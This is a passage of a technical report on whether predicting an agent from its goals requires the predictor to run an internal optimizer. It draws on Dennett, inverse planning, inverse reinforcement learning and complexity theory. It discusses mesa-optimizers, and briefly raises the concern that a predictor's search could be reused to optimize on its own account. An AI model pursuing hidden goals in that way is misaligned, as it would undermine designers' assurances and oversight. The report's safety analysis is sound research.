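# Whether predicting an agent from its goals requires running an internal optimizer

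## Goal-based prediction and the argument that it contains an optimizer

People often predict what someone will do from that person's goals. Someone who knows that a neighbour wants to catch the 8:15 train, and that the neighbour thinks the station is to the north, expects the neighbour to walk north at about eight o'clock. Economists predict buyers this way. A computer program can do it too, by storing a description of what a person or machine wants and believes and deriving from it what that person or machine will do. In this report, the predictor is the system that makes the forecast, and the predicted agent is the person or system whose actions it forecasts.

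Knowing that the neighbour wants to catch the train is not enough to predict which streets the neighbour will take. To predict the route, a program seems to need to solve the neighbour's own planning problem, which is to find the actions that best serve a goal, given how the world responds. So it seems that any program that predicts an agent from its goals must contain a procedure for planning toward those goals, whether or not the programmers meant to include one. Whether this is true matters to AI safety researchers, because some of them hope to build predictors that have no goals at all, and a planning procedure is a large part of what makes a system good at pursuing a goal.

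### The intentional stance

The best-known description of goal-based prediction comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971), which considers a person playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. The player could use the laws of physics to trace the machine's physical state forward, which Dennett called the physical stance. This would work in principle but is hopeless in practice. The player could instead follow the program's instructions and trust the machine to carry them out, which is the design stance. Dennett thought the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complicated for this, even for the people who had written them. The remaining option is the intentional stance, in which the player assumes that the program plays well and works out the best move. More generally, taking this stance means asking what the most rational action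 for a system is, given its goals, its constraints and its information, including any misinformation.

Ten years later, Dennett (1981) set out the steps of the method in *True Believers*. The predictor treats the thing as a rational agent and works out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then which desires it ought to have. The predictor then expects it to act to further those desires in light of those beliefs. The predictor starts by assuming perfect rationality and lowers that estimate as the agent makes mistakes. Dennett describes the step from beliefs and desires to an action only as "a little practical reasoning", and adds that this reasoning will yield a decision in many cases but not all.

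Predicting the neighbour in the train example takes very little planning, but predicting the chess computer's move is as hard as chess itself. Among the reasons such a prediction may fail, Dennett noted in 1971 that the predictor may not be as good as the computer at finding the best move. A weak player can know that a strong program's goal is checkmate and still predict its moves badly. So in chess, at least for human players who use this method, the quality of the prediction depends on the predictor's own ability to plan. The method still helps a weak player, because most legal moves in a typical position have no merit, and ruling those out leaves perhaps half a dozen.

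Predicting an agent from its goals is attractive because it can take far less calculation than predicting it from its physics. In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett imagined a chess computer built inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one fixed rule. An observer can predict the grid perfectly by applying the rule to a few trillion cells over a few hundred thousand generations. An observer who realizes that the pattern is playing chess can instead work out White's most likely move in their head, but may be wrong if the program plays badly or stray debris breaks the machine. This observer avoids simulating the grid but still has to find the move. Dennett treats the choice of description as a trade-off among compactness, errors and the work of calculation. He describes two people who both get rich betting on the same series of data, one by using a simple pattern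 and tolerating many exceptions, the other by using a complicated pattern with fewer exceptions and working much harder for each prediction.

Predicting an agent from its goals does not reveal the machinery inside it. Dennett counts anything that the strategy predicts reliably as an intentional system, including a thermostat. He excludes the lectern in his lecture hall because ascribing a goal has to improve the prediction. Someone could suppose that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants to stay there, and would correctly predict that it stays put, but everyone already knew that it would.

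### Two ways to model a courier

A small example lets us count the work. A courier travels on a 10-by-10 grid of junctions, bound for one of the 100 junctions. At each junction, the courier can move north, east, south or west unless the edge of the grid or a closed street blocks the way. The grid has 180 street segments, 90 east–west and 90 north–south, and any of them may be closed. The courier knows which ones are closed and wants to arrive in as few moves as possible. The predictor can see where the courier is and which streets are closed. With a destination to ascribe to the courier, it must name the courier's next move.

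A goal-based model of the courier consists of a goal, the courier's beliefs about the world and a degree of rationality, and the predictor has to derive the move from these. They take little storage. Seven bits are enough to pick out one destination among 100, 180 bits record which segments the courier believes to be closed, and a single rationality parameter sets how reliably the courier picks the better moves. The predictor also needs a planner, a procedure that solves the planning problem at run time. The planner can be a short piece of code that serves every destination and every pattern of closures, but it has to work out the route again for each new closure or destination.

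A policy model maps situations, and sometimes goals, directly to actions without comparing plans. Its simplest form is a table that lists the correct next move for each combination of junction, destination and closures. If every street is open, the table has 10,000 rows and fits easily on any computer. But if each of the 180 street segments can be open or closed, there are 2^180 possible combinations of closures, about 1.5 × 10^54, and the table needs about 1.5 × 10^58 rows. Looking up a row would still take almost no calculation, but no computer could store the table.

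Usable policy models therefore have to be smaller than the table. One candidate is the rule of taking any open street that leads towards the destination. On a grid with no closures, this rule always gives a move on a shortest route. When streets are closed, it can lead the courier into dead ends, or produce the wrong prediction that a sensible courier would enter them. Another candidate is a neural network trained on many past journeys. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, draw a similar contrast in chess between a network that proposes a move instantly and a program that explores a tree of possible continuations. They describe the network's learned behaviour as a form of implicit planning. That description does not specify what the network computes to produce its move, which matters for whether it contains an optimizer.

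Dennett's 1971 article already contains a small example of a policy model. A mouse sees a cat to its left and cheese to its right. The predictor can assume the mouse believes that it had better not go left if there is a cat on the left, and let it reason from there. Or the predictor can replace this belief with a rule that takes the mouse directly from the cat on the left to the conclusion that it had better not go left. Dennett says the predictor is free to choose, since the predictions are the same. But the mouse has only two options, and the example has no equivalent of a closed street.

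### What counts as an internal optimizer

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans, strategies or the like for those that score high on an objective function that the system represents explicitly. An objective function is a rule that gives each candidate a score. In the courier's case, the candidates are routes, and a route could score higher the fewer moves it takes to reach the ascribed destination.

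On this definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on which algorithm it runs, not on how well it performs. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle very well but runs no algorithm. The optimizer is the human designer, who searched through possible tools for one that would hold the water in. Most image classifiers are like the cap, because a training process tuned them to make few errors and they do not search for anything themselves.

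"Risks from Learned Optimization" is mainly concerned with trained models that are themselves optimizers, which it calls mesa-optimizers. It uses the term for the network as a whole, not for a sub-agent inside it. An internal optimizer can be any part of a system that performs a search and has an explicit objective. A forecasting program that uses a route-finder as a subroutine therefore contains an internal optimizer, even if it would be odd to call the whole program one.

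It also follows that the courier's own psychology doesn't matter, because the optimizer at issue, if there is one, is in the predictor. Hubinger and colleagues grant that even a bottle cap has an objective in a trivial sense, that of behaving exactly as it does, so we can't tell whether something searches by ascribing a goal to it. The courier might plan every journey afresh or follow a route learned years ago, and a predictor could run a planner to forecast the courier in either case.

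Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, which makes it hard to establish whether a given model is one. In the courier example, a procedure that lays out whole routes, measures them and keeps the shortest is clearly an optimizer. The giant table clearly is not, and Hubinger and colleagues say the same of tabular models in general. The rule of thumb is harder to classify. A programmer might implement it by scoring each of the four moves on the distance that would remain and taking the lowest score. That is a search through four candidates with an explicit objective, so it seems to fit the definition as worded, although hardly anyone who worries about optimizers has such a simple procedure in mind. The cases worth arguing about are those in which the system looks further ahead and compares plans several moves long.

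### The argument in four steps

With these terms in place, the suspicion that goal-based prediction smuggles in an optimizer becomes an argument that one can check.

1. A goal does not name an action. A courier bound for the north-east corner may go north or east, or may even head west for a while if closures block the direct streets. The destination is the same throughout.
2. To get from the goal to the action, the predictor has to solve the predicted agent's planning problem.
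3. Solving a planning problem means searching: generating candidate plans and keeping those that score well on the goal.
4. So a predictor with a compact goal-based model contains an internal optimizer.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest something close to this, more tentatively, when they write that predicting human behaviour might require running a process similar to human judgment. Dennett's early article supports the argument in a different way. He held that any theory which explains behaviour by beliefs, desires or messages takes out a loan of intelligence, because it presupposes something clever enough to read the messages and act sensibly on them. In such a theory, he wrote, "there a little man is concealed". He meant this as a complaint about unfinished explanations in psychology. Someone building a predictor can't leave that part unfinished, because the program will output nothing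 unless its code contains something that does the practical reasoning.

Step 1 is the safest. It fails only when the situation leaves one sensible move whatever the goal, as when the courier is in a dead end, or when the "goal" just describes the action. *How a predicted action is computed from a goal* tests this step by working through the calculation.

Step 2 is open to doubt because the predictor needs to know what the courier will do, which may differ from what would serve the courier best. A courier who always takes the high street plans poorly but is easy to predict. Dennett observed that as we discover more flaws in an agent's reasoning, predicting from the intentional stance becomes cumbersome, and we end up predicting from the agent's design instead. *When the planning step can be skipped* examines the conditions under which a predictor can get from goal to action without solving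 the planning problem.

The most doubtful inference is in step 3, which assumes that solving an optimization problem requires running an optimization. Bengio and colleagues say that planning is essentially an optimization problem, and that seems right, because the correct answer is by definition the plan that does best. But a system can give that answer without running an optimization, as the 10,000-row table does for every journey on an open grid. Filling in the table required a search, but the search ended before the predictor received its first question. Doing the work of planning once, in training, so that later answers take little computation, is called amortization. How well it works beyond small tables is an empirical question, so *Predicting people with learned policies, with and without search* and *What networks trained on a planner's moves compute inside* both bear on this step.

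Step 4 depends on the word "compact". A predictor could hold a bulky policy model instead of a short goal-based one, unless something about its construction favours short programs. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate how that could happen with a maze. A general method for finding a path through any maze takes fewer bits to write down than a list of every turn through one long, complicated maze. A training process that selects for short description length (the number of bits needed to write a model as a program) might therefore arrive at a general maze-solver even if it only saw a single maze. This is a thought experiment, and they say the effect is less clear for realistic training methods. A preference for programs that run fast would favour stored answers instead. *How a speed prior scores a planner against a heuristic* and *Whether the fastest accurate predictor can still contain search*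 compare the effects of these two preferences.

### Why it matters for a predictor without goals

Bengio and colleagues propose a Scientist AI, a system meant to explain and predict the world without pursuing goals, and they maintain that a system can model agents, including humans, without being one. Such a system would constantly have to forecast what people do, and people are easiest to describe by what they want. If the four steps hold, each time the system derives a forecast from such a compact description, it searches for the actions that best serve somebody's goal. This does not refute Bengio and colleagues, because using a courier's destination to forecast the courier's route does not move anything towards the destination. But designers could no longer offer the simplest reassurance, that the system contains no machinery for optimizing. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a system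 able to reason about optimization could probably reuse the same machinery to optimize on its own account. Designers would then have to show that the search is used only for forecasting, which is harder than showing that there is no search. *Whether planning on another's behalf makes the predictor an agent* discusses what this would involve. If the argument fails at step 2 or step 3, it remains possible for a predictor to forecast people well without ever searching.

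## How a predicted action is computed from a goal

Psychologists, computer scientists and economists have built programs that predict people's actions from their goals, and these programs use the same two-part calculation. A planner computes how well each available move would serve the goal, and a choice rule turns the results into a probability for each move. The courier's grid is small enough to show the whole calculation.

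### Valuing each move

The planner takes as input a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe a decision problem in four parts. The states are the situations the agent can be in. The courier has 100 states, one for each junction, as long as no street opens or closes. The actions are the moves available in each state, here up to four. The transitions give the state that follows each action, or the probability of each possible next state if the outcome is uncertain. The reward is a number for each action in each state. The courier gets −1 for every move until arrival and 0 afterwards, so the route with the highest total reward is the one with the fewest moves.

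These ingredients don't yet tell the predictor which way the courier will go. A step east costs 1 whether it leads towards the destination or into a dead end, and the difference only shows up in later moves. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, counts those later moves in the value of the present one:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′), where V(s′) is the highest Q(s′,a′) among the actions a′ available in s′

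Here Q(s,a) is the total reward the agent can expect after taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. The courier's moves always succeed and γ can be 1, so the value of a move is −1 plus the value of the junction it leads to. The destination has value 0.

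The equation defines each value in terms of other values, so the program has to solve for them. Value iteration starts with a guess of 0 for every junction, then applies the equation to all of them in repeated sweeps until the numbers stop changing. After one sweep, every junction except the destination has the value −1. After two, every junction at least two moves away has the value −2. After k sweeps, the values are right for all junctions within k moves of the destination. On an open grid with the destination in a corner, the farthest junction is 18 moves away, so the program needs 18 sweeps. Each sweep checks the four sides of 100 junctions, for a total of about 7,200 checks.

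Because every move counts equally, breadth-first search gets the same numbers with less computation. It starts at the destination, marks the junctions one move away, then those two moves away, and so on. It examines the four sides of each junction once, for a total of about 400 street checks. This gives the distance to the destination from every junction, so the predictor can forecast the rest of the journey without searching again unless a street opens or closes.

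Both procedures fit Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer reasonably well. Value iteration compares the available moves at each junction and keeps the one that scores best on an objective written into the program, though it never lays out a whole route.

### From values to probabilities

People do not always make the best move, so a goal-based model usually includes a rule that allows for mistakes. The most common one makes P(a|s) proportional to exp(βQ(s,a)):

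P(a|s) = exp(βQ(s,a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s,a′))

The sum runs over all actions a′ available in s, and β is the rationality parameter. Suppose every street is open and the destination lies three junctions east and two north of the courier. The shortest route that starts north or east takes five moves, so Q is −5 for each of those actions. The shortest route that starts south or west takes seven, so Q is −7 for each.

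| β | North | East | South | West |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 36.6% | 36.6% | 13.4% | 13.4% |
| 1 | 44.0% | 44.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 49.1% | 49.1% | 0.9% | 0.9% |

At β = 0, the goal has no influence and the courier moves at random. As β grows, the probability of a wrong move approaches zero. North and east remain equally likely at any β, so even if the courier is perfectly rational and its destination is known, the predictor can't tell which of the two moves it will make. This supports step 1 of the argument, that a goal does not specify an action.

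On this grid, every wrong move adds two moves to the journey, one out and one back. At every junction, a given right move is therefore e^(2β) times as likely as a given wrong one, or about 7.4 times as likely when β is 1.

Changing β takes almost no calculation, and it doesn't reduce the calculation needed for planning. The program must compute the Q values before it can apply the rule, and this takes the same 400 checks whether the courier is careless or careful. A programmer could leave the planner out only if β were exactly 0.

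### When the goal is unknown

So far the predictor has known the destination. Usually it has to work out the goal from what the agent has done so far. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that people do this by running a model of planning in reverse. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each goal after some observed moves:

P(goal | moves) ∝ P(moves | goal) × P(goal)

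The choice rule gives P(moves | goal). With β = 1 and open streets, one step east multiplies the odds of a north-east destination over a north-west one by 7.4, and three steps east multiply them by about 400. To predict the next move, the program computes the move's probability under each goal and averages the results, weighted by each goal's current probability.

The planner has to run for each candidate goal. With 100 possible destinations, that means 100 breadth-first searches and about 40,000 street checks. A programmer could make a single prediction with at most 1,600 checks by searching outward from each junction next to the courier, since each search gives the distances to all 100 destinations. This method still requires searching, and judging how well each destination explains the courier's earlier moves takes more of these searches.

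Baker and colleagues tested their proposal in an experiment where 16 volunteers watched a dot move through a 17-by-9 grid with a wall and three marked goals, and rated how likely each goal was. A model in which the dot keeps one goal throughout correlated with the average ratings at 0.82, while a model that allowed the goal to change along the way correlated at 0.97. The single-goal model fitted best with β at 0.5, against 2.0 for the changing-goal model, because it could account for a detour only as noise. A low fitted β may therefore mean that the modeller has left out one of the agent's goals, not that the agent is irrational.

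A much simpler rule, that the dot is probably heading for whatever it last moved towards, reached 0.96 in the same experiment. It failed mainly where the latest move was ambiguous but earlier ones were not, for instance when the dot had gone around a wall instead of through a gap in it. In another experiment, 23 volunteers saw a dot's earlier trips and predicted which of two paths it would take from a new starting point. Their answers had a correlation of 0.96 with the predictions of a planning model that allowed for a stop on the way, but only 0.54 with those of an extended version of the simple rule.

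This is good evidence that people take an agent's whole path into account, but weaker evidence that they plan on the agent's behalf, because Baker and colleagues never compared their planning model with a predictor that doesn't plan. Even their simple rule was a special case of the planning model, with a goal that can change after every move. The study also leaves open whether people simulate others using their own planning processes or apply a theory of how rational agents behave.

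### Learning what drivers and managers want

The courier only wants to arrive quickly, but a taxi driver may also care about left turns, fuel and the type of road. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of recovering a reward function from behaviour. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) did this for 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using more than 100,000 miles of GPS data. The road network had over 300,000 states, one for each road segment, and 900,000 transitions. The reward for a route was a weighted sum of 22 features, such as miles of interstate and number of hard left turns, whose weights the program had to learn.

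Ziebart and colleagues' method assigns probabilities to whole routes, in proportion to exp(reward), rather than applying the β rule at each junction. Suppose three equally good routes lead to a destination, and two of them begin on the same street. The β rule gives that street half the probability, so its two routes get 25% each and the third gets 50%. Their method gives each route a third. Pittsburgh has too many routes for a program to list, so theirs works backwards from the destination, adding up the exponentiated rewards of all the ways to finish the trip from each road segment. Taking the logarithm at each step gives the Bellman equation with a "soft" maximum, where V(s) is log Σ exp(Q(s,a)) instead of the highest Q.

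To learn the weights, the program compares the features of the drivers' routes with those of the routes it predicts, adjusts the weights and predicts again. Each adjustment requires a new pass over the possible routes, so to save time Ziebart and colleagues considered only a fixed set of reasonably good ones.

The program received the start and destination of each of 7,403 test trips. The route it rated most likely matched, on average, 78.8% of the driver's route by distance, compared with 72.4% for a program that predicted the fastest route. It matched at least 90% of the driver's route on 53.0% of trips, compared with 43.1% for the fastest-route program. Learning drivers' preferences clearly improved the predictions, although planning the fastest route to a known destination already matched most of the distance driven.

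Ziebart and colleagues also explain why they didn't learn the drivers' turns directly, as a policy model would. A road closure can change the likely turns across the whole network, so such a model needs separate turn probabilities for every destination and every set of conditions, with very little data for each. The courier's table was impossible for the same reason. They argue this point but did not include a policy model in their comparison.

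Economists had used a similar calculation two decades earlier. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, modelled the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. In Iskhakov's course notebook on the problem, each bus comes in once a month and Zurcher chooses between ordinary maintenance and replacing the engine. Replacement costs more now but makes later months cheaper, so predicting his choice means weighing future costs as he would. If he cared only about this month's bill, the predictor would only need to compare the two options' costs for that month.

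Rust's method, the nested fixed point, has two loops. The outer loop tries out values for the unknown parameters of Zurcher's costs to find those that make his recorded decisions most probable. For each trial value, the inner loop solves the Bellman equation to find out what a manager with those costs would do. Such problems generally have no closed-form solution, as Rust notes in *Nested Fixed Point Maximum Likelihood Algorithm*, so the inner loop has to solve them numerically. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), the inner loop uses a soft version of value iteration, which makes it very similar to the Pittsburgh method.

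The same lecture note shows how quickly the inner loop's computation grows. A program that divides mileage into 100 levels has 100 states to value, and one that tracks three such quantities has a million. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the method's computational burden to solving the inner problem for every trial value, and reports that newer estimators that avoid the inner loop can be up to a thousand times faster (see *When the planning step can be skipped*). *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) still uses Rust's method as a benchmark, under the favourable assumption that the program knows exactly how the world responds to each action.

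### Less rational as noisier, or as searching less

The β rule treats every mistake as a slip by someone who has worked out the right answer. In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) object that this makes an action's probability depend only on how good the action actually is, not on how hard its value is to work out.

A dead end shows the problem. Suppose the courier's route starts north. The street to the east looks more direct, but closures make it a dead end six junctions further on. The courier chooses between north and east at the start, then between going on and turning back each time. With β = 1, the model gives a chance of about 3 in a million that the courier walks straight to the end. Even lowering β to 0 raises the chance to only 1 in 64. But a courier who knows about the closures and doesn't think six moves ahead could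 easily walk all the way.

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) limits how much the planner searches. The model agent searches until it has examined a randomly drawn number of states, then commits to a partial plan towards the most promising state it has found. It plans again when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens. The predictor keeps a collection of hypotheses, each with a goal and a partial plan, and drops those that fit the agent's behaviour badly. It calls the planner only when a hypothesis has no planned move for the agent's current situation.

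Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared this with a standard method that runs value iteration for each possible goal and then applies the β rule. The task was to identify the agent's goal in four settings: a taxi picking up a passenger, a maze with locked doors and gems, blocks that spell words, and an attack on computer servers. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after three-quarters of the agent's moves, and how many states it examined.

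| Setting | Goals | Possible states | True goal first: partial plans | True goal first: value iteration | States examined: partial plans | States examined: value iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 125 | 67% | 92% | 1,429 | 10,000 |
| Doors and gems | 3 | about 10^5 | 74% | 33% | 2,099 | 250,000 |
| Block words | 5 | about 10^5 | 91% | 56% | 2,506 | 250,000 |
| Server attack | 20 | about 10^30 | 87% | 5% | 13,321 | 250,000 |

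In the maze and the server attack, value iteration did no better than chance because it used up its allotted steps before its values converged. When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave it the states the agents would visit in advance, it beat the partial-plan method in all four settings at this stage of the journey. So the main advantage of partial plans here was that they needed much less search. The test also somewhat favoured partial plans, because the predictor used the same model that generated the agents that made mistakes. But in a pilot study with eight volunteers, the partial-plan method's guesses about goals in the maze had a correlation of 0.89 with human guesses, compared with 0.51 for value iteration, even when it had the advance information.

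Jacob and colleagues also estimate how much each agent searches. Their program infers the agent's goals along with its latent inference budget, which is an unknown number of planning steps. A search that goes 20 moves deep passes through every shallower depth, so if the program keeps the intermediate results, it can test all 20 budgets with only the computation needed for the largest.

The first test used simulated agents that searched between 1 and 20 moves ahead in a maze with five exits. The method predicted 44% of the agents' next moves, against 20% for a fitted β model, and recovered the budgets almost perfectly. This was an easy test, because the simulated agents searched in exactly the way the method assumes.

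The gains on human data were much smaller. In a game where one player describes a colour so that another can pick it out, estimating budgets made practically no difference to accuracy. In chess, a neural network that imitates human moves without searching predicted 42.1% of moves. Adding a search of 100 positions raised this to 43.6%, and estimating a separate distribution of budgets for each level of player raised it to 44.2%. The estimated budgets seem to measure something real, because they were larger for stronger players and in games with more time per move. *Predicting people with learned policies, with and without search* covers how well networks that imitate people without searching can predict them.

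Lower rationality can therefore mean a noisier choice or a shorter search, and the two take different amounts of computation to predict. For a noisy courier with a known destination, the program solves the whole problem, which takes about 400 street checks, and then adds the noise. If the courier instead looks three moves ahead, the program only has to check the streets around the courier's junction, the four junctions next to it and the eight beyond those. This takes 52 checks, plus a rough score for each junction where the search stops.

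A limited budget makes the internal optimizer smaller but does not remove it, since even 52 checks are a search. Step 2 of the argument, that the predictor must solve the predicted agent's planning problem, holds for all of these methods, at least up to the agent's own limits, because their designers built a planner into the predictor. The methods predict drivers and chess players fairly well, but this does not show that a predictor needs a planner.

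## When the planning step can be skipped

Suppose a program correctly predicts an optimal courier's next move at every junction, for every destination and every pattern of closures. Anyone who has the program can deliver parcels by the shortest possible route without knowing how to plan. They make the predicted move at each junction until they arrive.

Computer scientists call this kind of argument a reduction, because it turns one problem (acting optimally) into another (predicting an optimal agent). The only added step is asking the predictor one question per move. Predicting an optimal agent must therefore take about as much computation as choosing an optimal move, since otherwise the predictor could be used to choose moves with less computation. This is why Dennett's weak chess player can't reliably predict a strong program, since a player who could would also be able to play strongly.

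The reduction assumes the agent is optimal and the predictor is right in every situation. A program that is right 90% of the time, with its errors spread at random, gets every move of an 18-move journey right only about 15% of the time. On the grid, the errors only make the walk longer, but in chess one bad move can lose the game. A predictor that is usually right may therefore be much easier to build than an optimal player. The reduction also allows the program to find its answers in any way. On a grid with no closures, the 10,000-row table works as well as a planner.

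### How hard it can be to act optimally

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, meaning the length of the problem's description. An algorithm whose steps grow exponentially soon becomes impractical as the input gets larger. *Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable* (Zeppi and Blokpoel, 2017) gives an example with an input of size 50. An algorithm that takes 50² steps finishes in 25 milliseconds, while one that takes 2^50 steps needs about 357 years.

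The easiest case is a Markov decision process whose description lists every state. Researchers already knew how to solve these in polynomial time when Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved, in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, that they are among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time, so splitting the work among many processors probably can't speed it up very much. If each action has only one possible outcome, as the courier's actions do, many processors can solve the problem very fast. Littman, Dean and Kaelbling (1995) cautioned in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* that a method can be efficient in theory and still too slow for large problems.

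Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also considered agents that can't see the whole state, such as a courier who only discovers a closure on reaching it. These problems are PSPACE-complete, meaning they are among the hardest that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Most researchers believe they take more than polynomial time, though nobody has proved it. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis concluded that even with unlimited preparation, a program most likely can't act optimally in these problems using polynomial time and memory once it starts.

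Full information doesn't always make planning easy, because a short description can cover a huge number of states. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, studied problems described by a list of conditions that can be true or false, such as "the gate is open". Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and postconditions, which hold afterwards. If the agent can open and close 180 gates, a list of 180 conditions covers 2^180 states. Bylander showed that deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete, even if the agent knows everything about its situation, its actions never fail, and each action has at most two preconditions and two postconditions.

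This result applies to a planner that has to handle every problem in the class. A single problem might still have a short policy that is hard to find but easy to use. Allender, Arora and colleagues (2002), in *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics*, compare this to colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points share a colour. Such a colouring can be very hard to find, even though its description is short.

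Allender and colleagues proved that some compactly described problems have no short policy. Their proof builds on a game in which a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier that a claim is true. The verifier has modest computing power and asks random questions to catch false claims. Every problem in PSPACE has such a game. Allender and colleagues turn the verifier into an environment, where its internal configuration is the state, the prover's messages are the agent's moves, and the agent earns a reward if the verifier accepts. This environment has a short description because each bit of the next state depends on only a few bits of the current one.

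Suppose a small circuit could choose good moves in every such environment. Connecting it to the verifier in place of the prover would create a small device for solving PSPACE problems. The proof assumes that no such small device exists for some of these problems, as most complexity theorists believe, so the small circuit can't exist either. This again reduces acting to predicting, since a circuit that predicts a good prover's moves can take the prover's place. Allender and colleagues show that even a policy that earns only a modest fraction of the best possible reward can't be small.

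In *On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Huang and Russell (2024) found a similar gap in a different setting. For a broad class of problems, small circuits with a fixed number of layers can compute the transitions and rewards, but circuits with a fixed number of layers must be exponentially large to compute the optimal Q values. This doesn't rule out a much smaller circuit with more layers.

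For the problems in Allender and colleagues' proof, training cannot produce a small network that acts well. A fast planner is impossible too, because any program that runs in polynomial time can be converted into a circuit of polynomial size, and this would give the small circuit that the proof rules out. A compact goal-based model does exist for these problems, since the goal and an exhaustive planner both fit in a short program, but it would take far too long to produce even one prediction.

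### Agents that can't solve the problem either

A predictor doesn't need to predict an optimal agent for problems like these, because it will never encounter one. A courier with two seconds to choose a street makes whatever choice two seconds of thought can produce. A program that contains a copy of the courier's decision procedure can run it on the same situation and get the same answer with about the same amount of computation. If the problem is too hard for the courier, the copy makes the same mistake. The reduction still applies, but it only shows that the predictor must do enough work to choose as well as this courier does in two seconds.

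To skip the planning step, a predictor needs to know the agent's procedure as well as its goal. Blocks world, a standard test problem in planning research, shows why. An agent moves blocks one at a time between stacks on a table until it has the stacks it wants. Bylander points out that one fixed rule always works: put every block on the table, then build the stacks from the bottom up. An agent with the same goal could instead take the shortest plan, but finding that plan is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a polynomial-time method.

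Suppose five blocks stand in a tower, a sixth stands alone, and the agent wants the top block moved onto the sixth. An agent that looks for the shortest plan makes one move, while one that follows the fixed rule makes eight, starting by putting the top block on the table. Both have the same goal and information, so a predictor that knows only those can't tell which agent it is watching. A rationality parameter doesn't help much, because the second agent isn't choosing at random. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) similarly criticizes most Bayesian models of goal inference for attributing mistakes to noise in single actions, and so missing mistakes in plans and goals.

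Copying the agent's procedure limits the computation needed for prediction, but it doesn't necessarily remove the search. If the courier compares routes, the copy does too, and the predictor contains an internal optimizer. If the courier follows a fixed rule, the copy just follows that rule. So whether a copying predictor searches depends on the courier's psychology, which isn't true of a predictor that plans from the goal. The copy may also take much more storage than a goal, since describing how a particular person picks a street could take a very long program.

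### When goals can be inferred quickly

If the predictor doesn't know the goal, it also has to infer it from the agent's actions, which can itself be hard. In *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable*, Blokpoel (2010) analysed the models that Baker and colleagues used for their moving dots. He found them tractable (computable in polynomial time), but they allow only one goal at a time, or one main goal with a subgoal.

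People often have several goals at once. In Blokpoel's example, a mother hears her son's stomach rumble and sees him search the kitchen, reject a sour apple and happily eat a candy bar. She concludes that he was hungry and wanted something sweet. Inferring goals becomes NP-hard if the predictor has to consider combinations like this. Blokpoel proved this by translating a logic puzzle into a goal inference problem. Each goal stands for a statement that may be true or false, and each observed action stands for a condition that only some combinations of statements satisfy. Finding goals that explain all the actions solves the puzzle.

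*A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference* (Blokpoel, Wareham and colleagues, 2013) worked out which restrictions make the problem tractable. Zeppi and Blokpoel report that it is tractable if each goal can take few values (the son's hunger might be big, medium or little) and either the agent has few goals at once or one explanation is much more probable than all the others combined. If each goal can take many values, watching only a few actions doesn't make the problem tractable, even if the agent also has few actions to choose from and few goals at once.

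Zeppi and Blokpoel used these results to test a proposal by the philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki, who thinks that imitation, teaching and shared norms make people similar enough to be easy to interpret. Every known way to make the computation tractable requires each goal to have few possible values, and Zeppi and Blokpoel found no known cultural mechanism that would ensure this.

These results don't count the computation needed for planning. The input to the inference problem already includes the probability of each action given each combination of goals, which the planner computes in a program like that of Baker and colleagues. A predictor could therefore have an easy inference problem and still need a computationally intensive planner to produce the input.

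### Moves that need no look-ahead

Predicting even a perfectly rational agent can take very little planning if the agent has a dominant action, which is one that does at least as well as every alternative, whatever happens next. Suppose bidders submit sealed bids for a painting, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Someone who values the painting at $800 can do no better than bid $800. Bidding less might lose the painting when it would have cost less than $800, and bidding more might win it for more than $800. The predictor only needs to know how much the bidder values the painting, and can ignore everyone else's plans.

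This stops working if the winner has to pay their own bid, because the bidder then wants to bid less than $800, and how much less depends on what the others are likely to bid. Even under the original payment rule, the prediction fails for a bidder who doesn't see why $800 is the best bid. The courier has a dominant move only in some places, such as a junction with one open street, so a predictor can't rely on dominance for a whole journey.

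### Formulas and fixed rules

In the game of Nim, two players take turns removing any number of counters from one pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A program could find the best move by searching through possible continuations, but mathematicians have found a formula, which is to write the pile sizes in binary and make a move that leaves an even number of 1s in every column.

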